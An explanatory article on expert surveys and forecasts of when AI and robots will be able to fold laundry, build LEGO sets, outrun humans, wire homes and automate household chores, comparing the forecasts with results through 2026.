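# Expert forecasts of when AI will match humans at physical and creative tasks

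## How experts are asked when AI will be able to do something

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of forecasts about artificial intelligence. Survey organizers contact researchers who publish on AI, describe something machines might one day do, and ask when they will be able to do it. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran a well-known series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI with academic partners in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its questions range from sorting lists of numbers to automating every human job. Several concern physical or creative work, such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO, wiring a house, composing a hit song and writing a bestselling novel. Since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put new questions to a standing panel of experts.

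### One answer about laundry

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Respondents filled in three numbers of years: how long until they saw a 10% chance that a machine could do this, how long until a 50% chance, and how long until a 90% chance. The median answers were 2, 5.5 and 10 years.

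Counting from mid-2016, she thinks there is a 10% chance that folding will be feasible by mid-2018, a 50% chance by about the end of 2021, and a 90% chance by mid-2026. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 50% includes the 10%. She therefore puts 40% on the period from 2018 to 2021, another 40% on 2021 to 2026, and the remaining 10% on later dates or never.

A plot of her probability against time can rise or stay level but can't fall, because anything feasible by 2021 is still feasible by 2026. This plot is a cumulative probability curve, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. If F(t) is the probability that the task becomes feasible within t years, her answers are F(2) = 0.10, F(5.5) = 0.50 and F(10) = 0.90. The researchers later draw a smooth curve through these three year-probability pairs.

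Some respondents misread the format. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues excluded 555 of the 17,793 answers in the 2023 data because the probability fell at later dates. They also excluded 117 answers whose three probabilities summed to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those people had probably tried to divide 100% among the three dates.

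A percentile is a date read off the curve. Our researcher's 10th percentile is 2 years away and her 90th is 10 years away. Her 50th percentile, called the median, is the date that she thinks the real one is equally likely to fall before or after. The eight years between her 10th and 90th percentiles roughly measure her individual uncertainty, the range of dates that one person considers possible.

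In this literature, "median" also refers to the middle answer when everyone's answers to the 50% question are ordered from soonest to latest. The 5.5 years for laundry is a median in both senses, because it is the middle one of the respondents' own median dates. The 2, the 5.5 and the 10 may well come from three different people, and possibly no respondent gave that exact set. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, count only 30 respondents for the laundry question, and those 30 answered two different versions of it.

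The version with three boxes for years uses the fixed-probabilities framing, in which researchers set probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and respondents fill in the years. In the fixed-years framing, respondents instead give probabilities for set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The median answers for laundry in this framing were 55%, 95% and 99%. Researchers assign the framings at random, and in 2022 and 2023 each respondent kept the same one throughout to limit confusion.

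Both framings measure the same curve, the probability that AI will be able to do a task within a given number of years. In the fixed-probability framing, experts are given a probability and estimate the years, while in the fixed-years framing they are given the years and estimate the probability. Someone who answers "10 years" for 90% should therefore answer "90%" for 10 years, but the median answer for 10 years was 55%. Across the surveys, the fixed-years framing produces later dates. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged over both.

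### What counts as feasible

All of these numbers depend on how "feasible" is defined. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, which preserves the wording respondents saw, defines a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" in under a year. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would want to. AI Impacts kept this definition in 2022 and 2023.

The test is more permissive than it may look. Laundry folding could count as feasible even when no machine folds laundry, as long as a leading lab could get a machine to do it within a year. Price doesn't matter either, so a robot that cost as much as a house would pass if it matched the store employee for quality and speed.

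Readers of such forecasts can easily confuse four events: a lab becoming able to do the task, a lab demonstrating it, a product doing it reliably, and most people using that product. A hypothetical folding robot called Tuck illustrates how far apart in time these events can be.

Suppose that in 2027 a large lab has the robot arms, training data and engineers to build Tuck, a laundry-folding robot, in ten months, but uses them for warehouse work instead. In 2029 a rival lab builds Tuck and films it folding a mixed pile of shirts and towels as fast as a store employee, in a tidy workshop with two engineers standing by. In 2034 a company starts selling a version that folds a family's laundry every week without an engineer, even in bad light and with a pet in the way. By 2050 more than half of households own one.

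Someone who says in 2026 that robot folding is a year away and someone who says that it is 24 years away would both be right about Tuck. They would be talking about different events, and only the one in 2027 is what the researcher surveys ask about. It is also the one that outsiders can't see. The film from 2029 proves that the task was feasible by then, without showing how much earlier it became so. Had nobody built Tuck, the lack of a film would have proved very little. (A film may also prove less than it seems to, for instance if the robot handles only one kind of garment or works at half speed.)

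The last two gaps are likely to be longer for physical tasks than for creative ones. A program that writes good songs can reach millions of people soon after it works, since copying software costs almost nothing. Robots need factories and parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from this difference and asks how quickly industry could build robots after a large leap in what they can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says the slowest step takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale, and his examples include domestic electrification and container shipping. He is generalizing from the history of technologies that reshaped whole economies, and a single household appliance could spread faster.

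Other forecasts are about the later events themselves. On the forecasting website Metaculus, people estimate the chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. This forecast is about a product and its price, so it measures something different from a forecast of when a task will be "feasible".

### All tasks, all jobs and single tasks

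For their broadest questions, the researchers use a different test that includes cost. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines without human help can do every task better than human workers and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, the researchers ask respondents to leave out work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so FAOL could arrive before anyone has lost a job.

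The survey introduces the two questions differently. Respondents who get the HLMI question are asked it directly and told to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. (Its fixed-years version ends at 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in 2016, which the researchers kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.) Those who get the FAOL question first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable, give dates for that one, and finally give dates for all occupations together.

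Respondents predict that full automation of labor (FAOL) will come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

A third method estimates when human-level AI will arrive without asking for a date. Respondents say how long they have worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area has covered in that time. If someone says their area has covered 20% of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years at a constant pace, leaving 20 years to go.

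Surveys also ask about single tasks, such as folding laundry, because a date for HLMI gives almost no information about when AI will be able to do any particular task. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so one difficult task can delay it for decades after robots are folding shirts in every shop. Single tasks can also matter in themselves. Grace (2017) writes that some of those on the list would be enough to upend an industry, without anything like human-level AI. Forecasts for single tasks can also be checked sooner. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues point out that milestones with dates in the next decade provide evidence about how reliable the individual forecasters are. A forecast of HLMI for the second half of the century can't be checked in this way for a very long time.

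Asking about single tasks also has a weakness, because tasks are easy to mistake for jobs. AI Impacts gives the example of mathematics, where machines should be able to do the narrow task "math research" well before they could fill the occupation "math researcher". Similarly, a clothing store employee who folds shirts also advises customers, handles returns and notices shoplifters, and a machine would have to do all of this more cheaply to replace her.

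The milestones also set very different standards, which their short names don't show. For laundry, the standard is a median store employee, but in the five-kilometer race through city streets, a two-legged robot has to beat the fastest human runners. The LEGO task requires non-specialized robot hardware to build any set from its instructions. The pop song has to be good enough to reach the US Top 40, but it doesn't have to actually chart.

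### Who answers

AI Impacts finds its respondents in the author lists of leading AI conferences and journals. In 2016 it contacted authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because another survey team had the other half. For 2023 the researchers added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. None of the six is mainly a robotics venue, so many of the people who forecast when AI will manage the laundry and wiring tasks are probably experts on AI in general rather than on robot hands.

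Most people who are invited don't reply. Those with strong views about the future of AI may be more likely to reply, so the organizers kept the invitations vague about the subject. In 2023 they also offered one pilot group $50 and another nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and the organizers then extended the offer to everyone.

A different team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, ran the 2019 survey and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted a new set of NeurIPS and ICML authors and the 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of the earlier respondents, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their previous answers. For the new respondents, the team changed the definition of human-level AI to machines that outdo the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is a lower bar than every task.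 AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own for this reason.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, instead surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can tell a change in opinion from a change in who responded. The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public also took part. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that recent waves have included one on robotics.

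Panelists also write down their reasons, and they often forecast events that anyone could later check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question about whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. It is much harder to determine whether a lab could have built a machine to fold laundry if it had chosen to.

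| Survey | When people answered | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors, NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | 21% | Grace and colleagues |
| 2019 | September–October 2019, some in March 2020 | 2,652 authors, NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 524 (296 in the forecasts) | 20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | About 4,271 authors, NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | 17% | AI Impacts |
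| 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022, 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% | Grace and colleagues |
| LEAP, Wave 2 | August–September 2025 | Standing panel | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters, 1,022 members of the public | Does not apply | LEAP |

In the researcher surveys, the date for each task is based on forecasts from far fewer people than the total number of respondents. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts asks each person about a few randomly chosen tasks. In 2016, each person received four of 32 tasks, which left between 24 and 52 respondents per task. The 2023 list had 39 tasks, including seven new ones such as house wiring, and each person again received four. That survey had 2,778 respondents, but after skipped and unusable answers, each task had around 250 forecasts, or roughly 125 for each of the two question framings.

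## Folding, building, running and wiring: forecasts and results

In 2016 the researchers expected robots to fold laundry first, assemble LEGO sets some years later and outrun the fastest humans last. Public results have come in a different order. A two-legged robot has now run at a pace that no human can match over 5 km. Whether robots have met the laundry milestone is still disputed, and the LEGO milestone appears unmet. House wiring, added to the list in 2023, was forecast for a much later date than the other three tasks.

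The table gives two kinds of forecast. The numbers separated by slashes are the median number of years from the survey that respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, under the fixed-probabilities framing. The 2016 answers appear in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a 2023 blog post by the research organization Rethink Priorities, and the 2019 answers come from Zhang and colleagues. The single dates are aggregate forecasts, which show when a curve combining all respondents' answers reaches 50%.

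| Milestone | 2016 median answers | 2016 aggregate, 50% | 2019 median answers | 2023 aggregate, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2 / 5.5 / 10 years | 5.6 years (early 2022) | 3 / 10 / 15 years | By 2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5 / 10 / 15 years | 8.4 years (late 2024) | 4 / 9 / 14 years | By 2033 |
| Win a 5 km city race | 5 / 10 / 20 years | 11.8 years (early 2028) | Not asked | By 2033 |
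| Wire a new home | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Between 2033 and 2047 |

For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that all but six of the 39 tasks reach a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Wiring is one of the six. In their chart, laundry comes before LEGO and LEGO before the race, the same order as in 2016.

Grace and colleagues compared the 50% answers for these tasks from 2022 and 2023 under the fixed-probabilities framing, after trimming extreme values. The race came about 3.5 years closer. Laundry came 0.7 years closer and LEGO moved 0.4 years further away, but both changes are well within what chance could produce. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and many forecasts for language tasks moved closer, while those for laundry and LEGO barely changed.

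### Folding laundry

The laundry task is easier than it sounds. A robot only has to fold as fast and as well as a median store employee, and it can be a machine that stands at a table all day and does nothing else. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine article that lists the 2016 forecasts, shortens the task to folding "as well as the best humans", which is a much harder test.

Speed is the difficult part. The collar and sleeves of a crumpled shirt are often hidden, so a robot has to find them and spread the shirt out before it can fold it. People do this quickly, with a shake and a glance. The question also doesn't define "laundry". Store employees mostly refold clean shirts, sweaters and trousers that customers have picked up. A household load also includes odd socks, fitted sheets and inside-out sleeves, so a robot that passes on store clothes could still fail on household laundry.

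Respondents in 2016 disagreed a good deal about when AI would be able to fold laundry. According to a reanalysis by Zhang and colleagues, 14 people answered this question under the fixed-probabilities framing. The middle half of them put a 50% chance between 3 and about 9 years away, and one person said 100 years. For a 90% chance, the latest answer was 200 years.

By 2019 the extreme answers had gone, and no respondent put the 50% date more than 15 years away. But the median had risen from 5.5 years to 10, which moved the median date from the end of 2021 to late 2029. Part of that change may come from the question's wording, because the 2019 survey asked when the task would be "achieved and made public", which can happen long after a lab becomes able to do it. When asked about fixed dates instead, the median respondent in 2019 gave laundry folding a 50% chance within five years. Fewer than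 20 people answered each version, so neither median deserves much weight.

Rethink Priorities judged in February 2023 that the laundry milestone had not been met. It counted only public achievements and allowed labs one year after each forecast date to deliver. Under that rule, the median 50% date for laundry had just come due, so laundry was one of the few tasks on which respondents had leaned towards expecting success by then and were, on this reading, wrong.

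Folding robots have improved since, though the best-known results each cover only part of the task:

- In 2022 SpeedFolding, a two-armed system at the University of California, Berkeley, folded crumpled garments in under two minutes each on average and succeeded 93% of the time. A store employee needs a fraction of that time.
- In April 2025 the startup Dyna Robotics reported that its robot had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate above 99%. This works out at roughly 100 seconds per napkin, and a napkin is a far simpler object than a shirt.
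- In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had folded 50 items of laundry that it had never handled before, in a home that was new to it.

These results are good evidence on reliability and unfamiliar clothes, but weak evidence on speed. Anyone who requires a robot to keep pace with a store employee through a mixed pile can fairly call the milestone unmet, and the median 90% date from 2016 passed in the middle of 2026. But the survey asked only whether a leading lab could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. Small companies produced two of the three results above, so it seems more likely than not that a top lab could do it by working only on folding speed for a year. The milestone's status is disputed, mostly over how much weight to give abilities that nobody has demonstrated.

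### Assembling any LEGO set

To meet this milestone, a robot must build any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, using "non-specialized robotics hardware". The question also included the most advanced result by 2016, a robot that had learned to join single large LEGO pieces.

The task has no time limit, so a robot that took a month to build a toy fire engine would still pass. It could photograph each brick after placing it and try again if the brick was crooked. The instructions show each step in pictures, so the robot doesn't have to design anything.

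The word "any" makes this task hard. The largest sets have around 10,000 pieces, and small errors add up over that many steps. If a robot places each piece correctly 99.9% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, its chance of finishing a 1,000-piece set without an error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For a 10,000-piece set, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. To finish the 1,000-piece set nine times out of ten, the robot could make only about one error in 9,500 placements. These odds don't apply to a robot that notices and fixes bad placements, so the ability to recover from errors probably matters more here than precision. Sets also contain stickers, strings, rubber tires and gears that have to mesh, which a method that only stacks bricks can't handle.

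The word "non-specialized" also matters a great deal. A group at Carnegie Mellon University has industrial arms that build LEGO structures with a tool designed for gripping bricks. That tool would seem to break the rule in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. It would have been fine in 2019, because Zhang and colleagues changed the wording to "specialized robotics hardware". Their version is therefore easier to meet on hardware, but harder in that someone has to achieve the task publicly.

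Those two changes had opposite effects, and the median 50% answer went from 10 years in 2016 to 9 years in 2019. Because the surveys were more than three years apart, the calendar date still moved later, from 2026 to 2028. The aggregate forecast, which also uses the answers from the fixed-years framing, moved earlier, and Zhang and colleagues describe their respondents as more optimistic about LEGO than those of 2016. Only 13 people in 2016 and 17 in 2019 answered in the fixed-probabilities framing, and one of the 17 thought it would take 300 years to reach a 90% chance.

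Respondents to the 2019 survey also forecast when a fully autonomous robot would correctly assemble an IKEA chair, using the standard manual, faster than the median human. The median answers were 3, 5.5 and 10 years, which puts the 50% date in spring 2025, more than three years before the LEGO date. The earlier date makes sense if respondents saw generality as the main obstacle, since a chair is one object with a few dozen parts. In 2018, two industrial robot arms at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but programmers had given them the order of the steps, whereas the 2019 task included reading the manual.

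Rethink Priorities recorded the LEGO milestone as unmet in February 2023, when only the median 10% date had passed. In September 2025 the company Generalist AI showed two general-purpose robot arms copying small LEGO structures that a person had just built in front of them. The hardware fits the rule and the arms ran autonomously. But the structures had only a handful of bricks, and the robot copied a finished model, whereas the milestone requires following a booklet. Building every LEGO set would be a large step from there, even for a lab with a year to do it, so the milestone looks unmet. The median 50% date from 2016 has now passed, and the 90% date is 2031.

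### Outrunning the fastest humans

The running milestone requires a two-legged robot to outrun the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets. It is the only one of the four physical milestones that compares the robot with the world's best humans, which probably explains why respondents expected it later than the laundry and LEGO milestones.

In other ways the task is easier. The robot needs no fingers and repeats one movement a few thousand times on a hard, mostly flat surface. Its builders can choose its leg length, motors and cooling just for running. But it must carry enough battery power, keep its joints from overheating, and stay upright through corners and over uneven paving, because one fall would probably lose the race.

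Beijing has held most of the races that count as evidence. The table's last column converts each result to a 5 km time at the same average speed.

| Runner | Event | Distance | Time | Equivalent over 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra (robot) | Beijing half marathon, April 2025 | 21.1 km | 2:40:42 | About 38:05 |
| Unitree H1 (robot) | World Humanoid Robot Games, Beijing, August 2025 | 1.5 km | 6:34 | About 21:55 |
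| Honor's robot | Beijing half marathon, April 2026 | 21.1 km | 50:26 | About 11:57 |
| Beatrice Chebet | Barcelona, December 2024 | 5 km | 13:54 | 13:54 |
| Berihu Aregawi | Barcelona, December 2021 | 5 km | 12:49 | 12:49 |

Both human times were world records when the athletes set them. In April 2025 the fastest robot was about as quick as a recreational jogger, but that comparison overstates its ability, because a person ran in front to guide it and its team changed the batteries three times. It also fell once. A year later the winning robot, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, steered itself around the course. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished about two minutes sooner but lost under rules that favored autonomous machines.

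The milestone is met, although nobody has run the exact race in the survey question. The robots ran in their own lane, their race was more than four times as long, and no elite 5 km runner took part. These differences don't seem important. Holding a speed over 21 km is harder than holding it over 5 km, and at the winner's average speed a robot would finish 5 km about 50 seconds ahead of Aregawi's time. Many of the other robots in these events fell or broke down, which would matter for a product, but the question is only whether a leading lab could do it.

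The timing is close to what the typical respondent expected. The median 50% answer in 2016 was ten years, or mid-2026, and the aggregate forecast was early 2028. Since "feasible" means that a lab could do it in under a year, the race became feasible somewhat before April 2026. If Honor needed less than a year for its robot, the race was already feasible when the company started work. The best public result then was between 22 and 38 minutes, so anyone judging from public races would have thought the milestone was many years away.

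### Wiring a new home

To meet the wiring milestone, an AI must physically install the electrical wiring in a new home. It receives a one-sentence description of the job and "the same information you would give a human", such as details about the house, but no more input from people.

Some features of the task make it easier for a machine. A new home has open walls and no furniture, so the machine doesn't have to fish cables through finished plaster. The question sets no required speed or price and doesn't rule out hardware made for the purpose. Much of the planning is desk work, such as deciding how many circuits the house needs, where they run and which rules apply.

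The physical work is long and varied. An electrician mounts boxes, drills through studs, pulls stiff cable around corners, strips it, joins it, fills the panel and later returns to fit switches and sockets. Much of this happens on a ladder or in a tight corner, in a building that changes from day to day as other trades work on it. Mistakes are also more dangerous than in LEGO assembly, since a loose connection hidden behind a wall can start a fire years later. The ban on further input makes the test harder, because an AI that finds a pipe in the way can't call the builder, as a human electrician could.

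Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for wiring more than ten years after the survey but before 2047, the date for HLMI. It falls between the dates for two AI research tasks, replicating a published machine-learning study and carrying out a new one well enough for a leading conference. Wiring was the only physical task among the seven new ones. Four of the seven had dates more than ten years away, compared with two of the 32 older tasks. The new questions were harder, and several describe whole projects to be completed from a single sentence of instruction with no further help. The late date for wiring may therefore be partly due to the job's length and the lack of help, as well as the manual work.

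Construction robots already do small parts of this work. The toolmaker Hilti sells a robot called Jaibot that drills holes in ceilings at positions taken from a digital building plan, with a worker in charge. Drilling at known points is perhaps the easiest part of an electrician's work for a robot, and it doesn't involve handling cable, which bends and springs back. No known public demonstration covers the wiring of a whole house, and it is hard to see how a lab could have progressed to that within a year from the demonstrations described here. This milestone is the most clearly unmet of the four, but it is also the least useful for judging the forecasters, because even the median forecast date is still at least seven years away.

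### Truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons

The surveys also cover three occupations that involve a lot of physical or face-to-face work. For these, AI Impacts uses the stricter test of full automation, which takes cost into account.

In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over the jobs of truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. Respondents expected a robot to match a store employee at one retail task, folding clothes, by early 2022, nine years before they expected machines to be able to take over the salesperson's whole job.

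Respondents from different parts of the world agreed about trucks and disagreed about shops. Grace and colleagues grouped the 2016 answers by where people had studied as undergraduates:

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 years | 10.6 years | 10.2 years |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 years | 20.2 years | 10.0 years |
| Surgeon | 46.4 years | 41.0 years | 31.4 years |

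Experts surveyed after 2016 forecast later dates for all three jobs than the 2016 respondents had. According to Grace and colleagues, the dates then moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, they moved about six years earlier for surgeons and three and a half years earlier for salespeople, with no measurable change for truck drivers.

In 2023 the 50% date was later than 2053 for surgeons but 2047 for HLMI. HLMI covers every task in surgery, so the date for surgeons should not be later. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the difference, but there is a similar and much larger gap between HLMI and FAOL. Respondents seem to give later dates whenever a question names a job.

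Respondents disagree widely even about a single ordinary job. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw 2023 answers about retail salespeople. Asked how likely full automation was to be feasible by 2043, respondents gave a median answer of 50%. The middle half of answers ranged from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% ranged from 10% to 98%. Among respondents who instead gave the year for a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

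A forecast related to trucking covers only the driving. Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019 when an autonomous vehicle would drive more safely and efficiently than the median human across a wide range of conditions. The median answers were 5, 10 and 20 years, so the 50% date falls in late 2029, two years after the 2016 forecast for the entire job of truck driver. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, though it soon put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. A fixed highway route in Texas is a favorable case. Truck drivers also work in snow and on city streets, secure their loads and deal with breakdowns. For the 2027 forecast to come true, a machine would have to do all of that for less than a driver costs.

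## Housework and care at home

In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked experts what percentage of the time "that currently goes into" a household task could be automated in five and ten years, rather than when a machine could do the whole task. For cooking, the average answers were 32% in five years and 46% in ten.

### What 46% of cooking time means

Suppose a household spends 60 minutes a day cooking. Automating 46% of that time would save about 28 minutes and leave people cooking for about 32. A vegetable chopper and an oven that monitors the roast might save that much, even if no machine could make dinner alone.

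A 46% chance of a robot cook is different from a forecast that machines will save 46% of cooking time. The robot would save all 60 minutes if it arrived and none if it didn't. The average saving is also about 28 minutes, so the two forecasts are easy to confuse. But an expert who is sure that gadgets will do nearly half of the work, and that no machine will do all of it, would put the time saved at 46% and the chance of a robot cook at 0%.

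The share does limit how high the probability can be. If an expert's answer is the average of what she expects, a 60% chance of full automation would by itself raise her answer to at least 60%. An expert who answers 46% can therefore put the chance of a robot cook anywhere from 0% to 46%.

Fox Business' *About 40% of domestic tasks could be automated in a decade* gives the right numbers for cooking (32%, rising to 46%) and laundry (43% in ten years), but misreports them as the percentage of experts who thought automation feasible. Nihon University's *Data and Methods*, from a follow-up research project, makes a similar mistake by calling the shares an "automation probability".

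### The 17 chores

The researchers identified 285 people in the UK and Japan with expertise in AI or related fields, and 65 agreed to take part. The participants came from universities, corporate research and business. The researchers sought similar numbers of women and men. The sample included 29 experts from the UK and 36 from Japan, and isn't statistically representative (University of Oxford, 2023).

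The experts answered a Delphi survey between September 2020 and June 2021. Each answered alone, then saw a summary of the group's answers with anonymous written reasons, and could revise. Of the 65 experts, 57 changed at least some of their estimates. The table's last column gives the standard deviation of the ten-year answers, which measures how far experts typically were from the average.

| Task | Share of time in 5 years | Share of time in 10 years | Standard deviation, 10 years (points) |
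|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% | 23 |
| Using services | 37% | 52% | 20 |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% | 23 |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% | 26 |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% | 23 |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% | 23 |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% | 26 |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% | 24 |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% | 22 |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% | 22 |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% | 22 |
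| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% | 18 |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% | 19 |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% | 25 |
| Escorting a child outside the home | 14% | 24% | 15 |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% | 18 |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% | 13 |

Across all 17 tasks, the experts' average forecast was a time saving of 27% in five years and 39% in ten. The ten-year average was 44% for housework and 28% for care. These averages give every task equal weight, however long people spend on it, so the 39%, which newspapers reported as "about 40%" of domestic work, can differ from the share of time a household would save. A parent who spends three hours a day on physical childcare and one hour on cooking would save about 65 of those 240 minutes, or 27%.

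Shopping probably comes first because the researchers defined automation very broadly, as any use of AI technology. An app that reorders groceries would count, even without a robot. The childcare estimates partly reflect what experts think parents will allow. The researchers had told them to consider only technical feasibility, but most of the written reasons for low estimates concerned privacy, child development and whether society would accept such machines.

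The experts also disagreed widely. For dish washing, the range within one standard deviation of the average was 21% to 73%. Averaged over all tasks, the most pessimistic expert expected 9% of the time to be automatable within ten years, and the most optimistic expected 72%. These forecasts were final, made after the experts had read one another's reasons. The typical standard deviation was 28 points before the revisions and 24 after.

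Some of the disagreement followed country and gender. UK experts gave higher averages than Japanese experts, 32% against 24% for five years and 42% against 36% for ten. (Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that the UK's ten-year estimates were 33% higher, but that figure fits the five-year answers. The ten-year gap is about 17%.) Men were more optimistic than women in the UK and less optimistic in Japan:

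| Group | UK, 5 / 10 years | Japan, 5 / 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% / 38% | 26% / 38% |
| Men | 34% / 46% | 22% / 35% |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in expert positions leave housework to their wives and so see little demand for automating it. This is plausible, and some of the men mentioned low demand, but the evidence is weak. With 29 experts in the UK, a few enthusiasts could account for the gap between men and women there. Profession mattered about as much as country. Ten-year forecasts averaged 35% among corporate researchers, 40% among academics and 42% among people in business. All of these gaps are small compared with the one between the individual experts who forecast 9% and 72%.

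The five-year forecasts reached their target dates between September 2025 and June 2026. They are hard to score because someone would have to estimate how much time the best available technology could save on each chore, whether or not households use it. Forecasts about a single robot are easier to check, at least when their conditions are precise.

### Betting on a household robot

The most detailed conditions come from Manifold, a website where people bet mostly play money on future events. To settle *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* as "yes", a robot anywhere in the world must meet all of these:

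- It finds its way around a variety of homes, including stairs or other level changes, pets and fragile objects.
- It does at least five complete chores from a list covering cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, houseplants and pets.
- It adapts to a household's routines and follows specific instructions.
- Its results are at least as good as most people's, and it takes no more than five times as long.
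- It fails in a way that needs human help no more than 5% of the time.
- Independent reviews or similar evidence document its work in real homes, with satisfied users.

The question sets no price limit, and the person who wrote it decides whether a robot qualifies. The 5% limit on failures is strict for a machine, but a robot that did five chores a day at exactly that failure rate would still need help on one or two days a week. It would complete all five chores without help on 77% of days (0.95 to the power of 5).

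Traders gave this robot a 67% chance in January 2025, 52% in July and 49% in December. The odds fell during a year of impressive demonstration videos. In the discussion below the question, several traders dismissed such videos because a company can choose the setting, train for it and film many attempts.

Metaculus forecasters were more confident about the robot under $20,000 that can learn new tasks from video. In July 2026, 112 of them put the chance of a commercial launch before 2030 at 74%. The two forecasts are compatible, because the Metaculus question doesn't require housework or a low failure rate, and a robot could learn from video while still being bad at laundry. Learning from video is the main remaining obstacle, since price is already a small one. *Where autonomy works*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of robot abilities, lists the Unitree G1 humanoid at $13,500 and 1X's home robot Neo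 at $20,000.

In October 2026, the software company SoftServe published a poll of 61 members of its own robotics team. Of these, 44% expected robots to become a familiar part of life for ordinary households in five to ten years, and 41% said it would take more than ten. 24 Канал's *Універсальні гуманоїдні роботи з’являться в домівках не раніше ніж за 5–10 років*, a Ukrainian news report on the poll, applies these dates to general-purpose humanoids in its headline, but the question was about robots in general. The staff named general-purpose humanoids among the hardest machines to build, along with systems that could fully replace skilled workers such as electricians. Asked which household robot would be the next hit after the robot vacuum cleaner, 27% chose a gardening robot and 11% an ironing robot. SoftServe says the poll doesn't represent the industry, and one team's shared experience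 could easily bias the results in either direction.

Members of the public are, if anything, more hopeful about the next few years. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* reports that 22% of Americans expect household robots to be common within five years and another 22% in six to ten. At SoftServe, at most 15% chose a date within five years.

### Chores in simulation

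The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run from Stanford University, tests robots on whole chores in simulated homes. A virtual robot with wheels, two arms and three cameras has to find the right objects, move between rooms and finish every step. The first edition, in 2025, had 50 chores. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry, says the chores ranged from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog and took 6.6 minutes on average.

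Organizers publish two scores, full success and the Q-score. An attempt is a full success only if the home ends up in exactly the required state. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that the Q-score also gives partial credit. If a chore has four conditions and the robot meets three, it gets a Q-score of 0.75 but no full success. Full success is usually the more useful measure for a household, since someone has to find and finish whatever the robot left undone.

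*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions. The time limits are multiples of the average time people needed when controlling the robot remotely.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit | 2 times human time | 1.5 times human time |
| Winner's full success | 12.4% | 48.2% |
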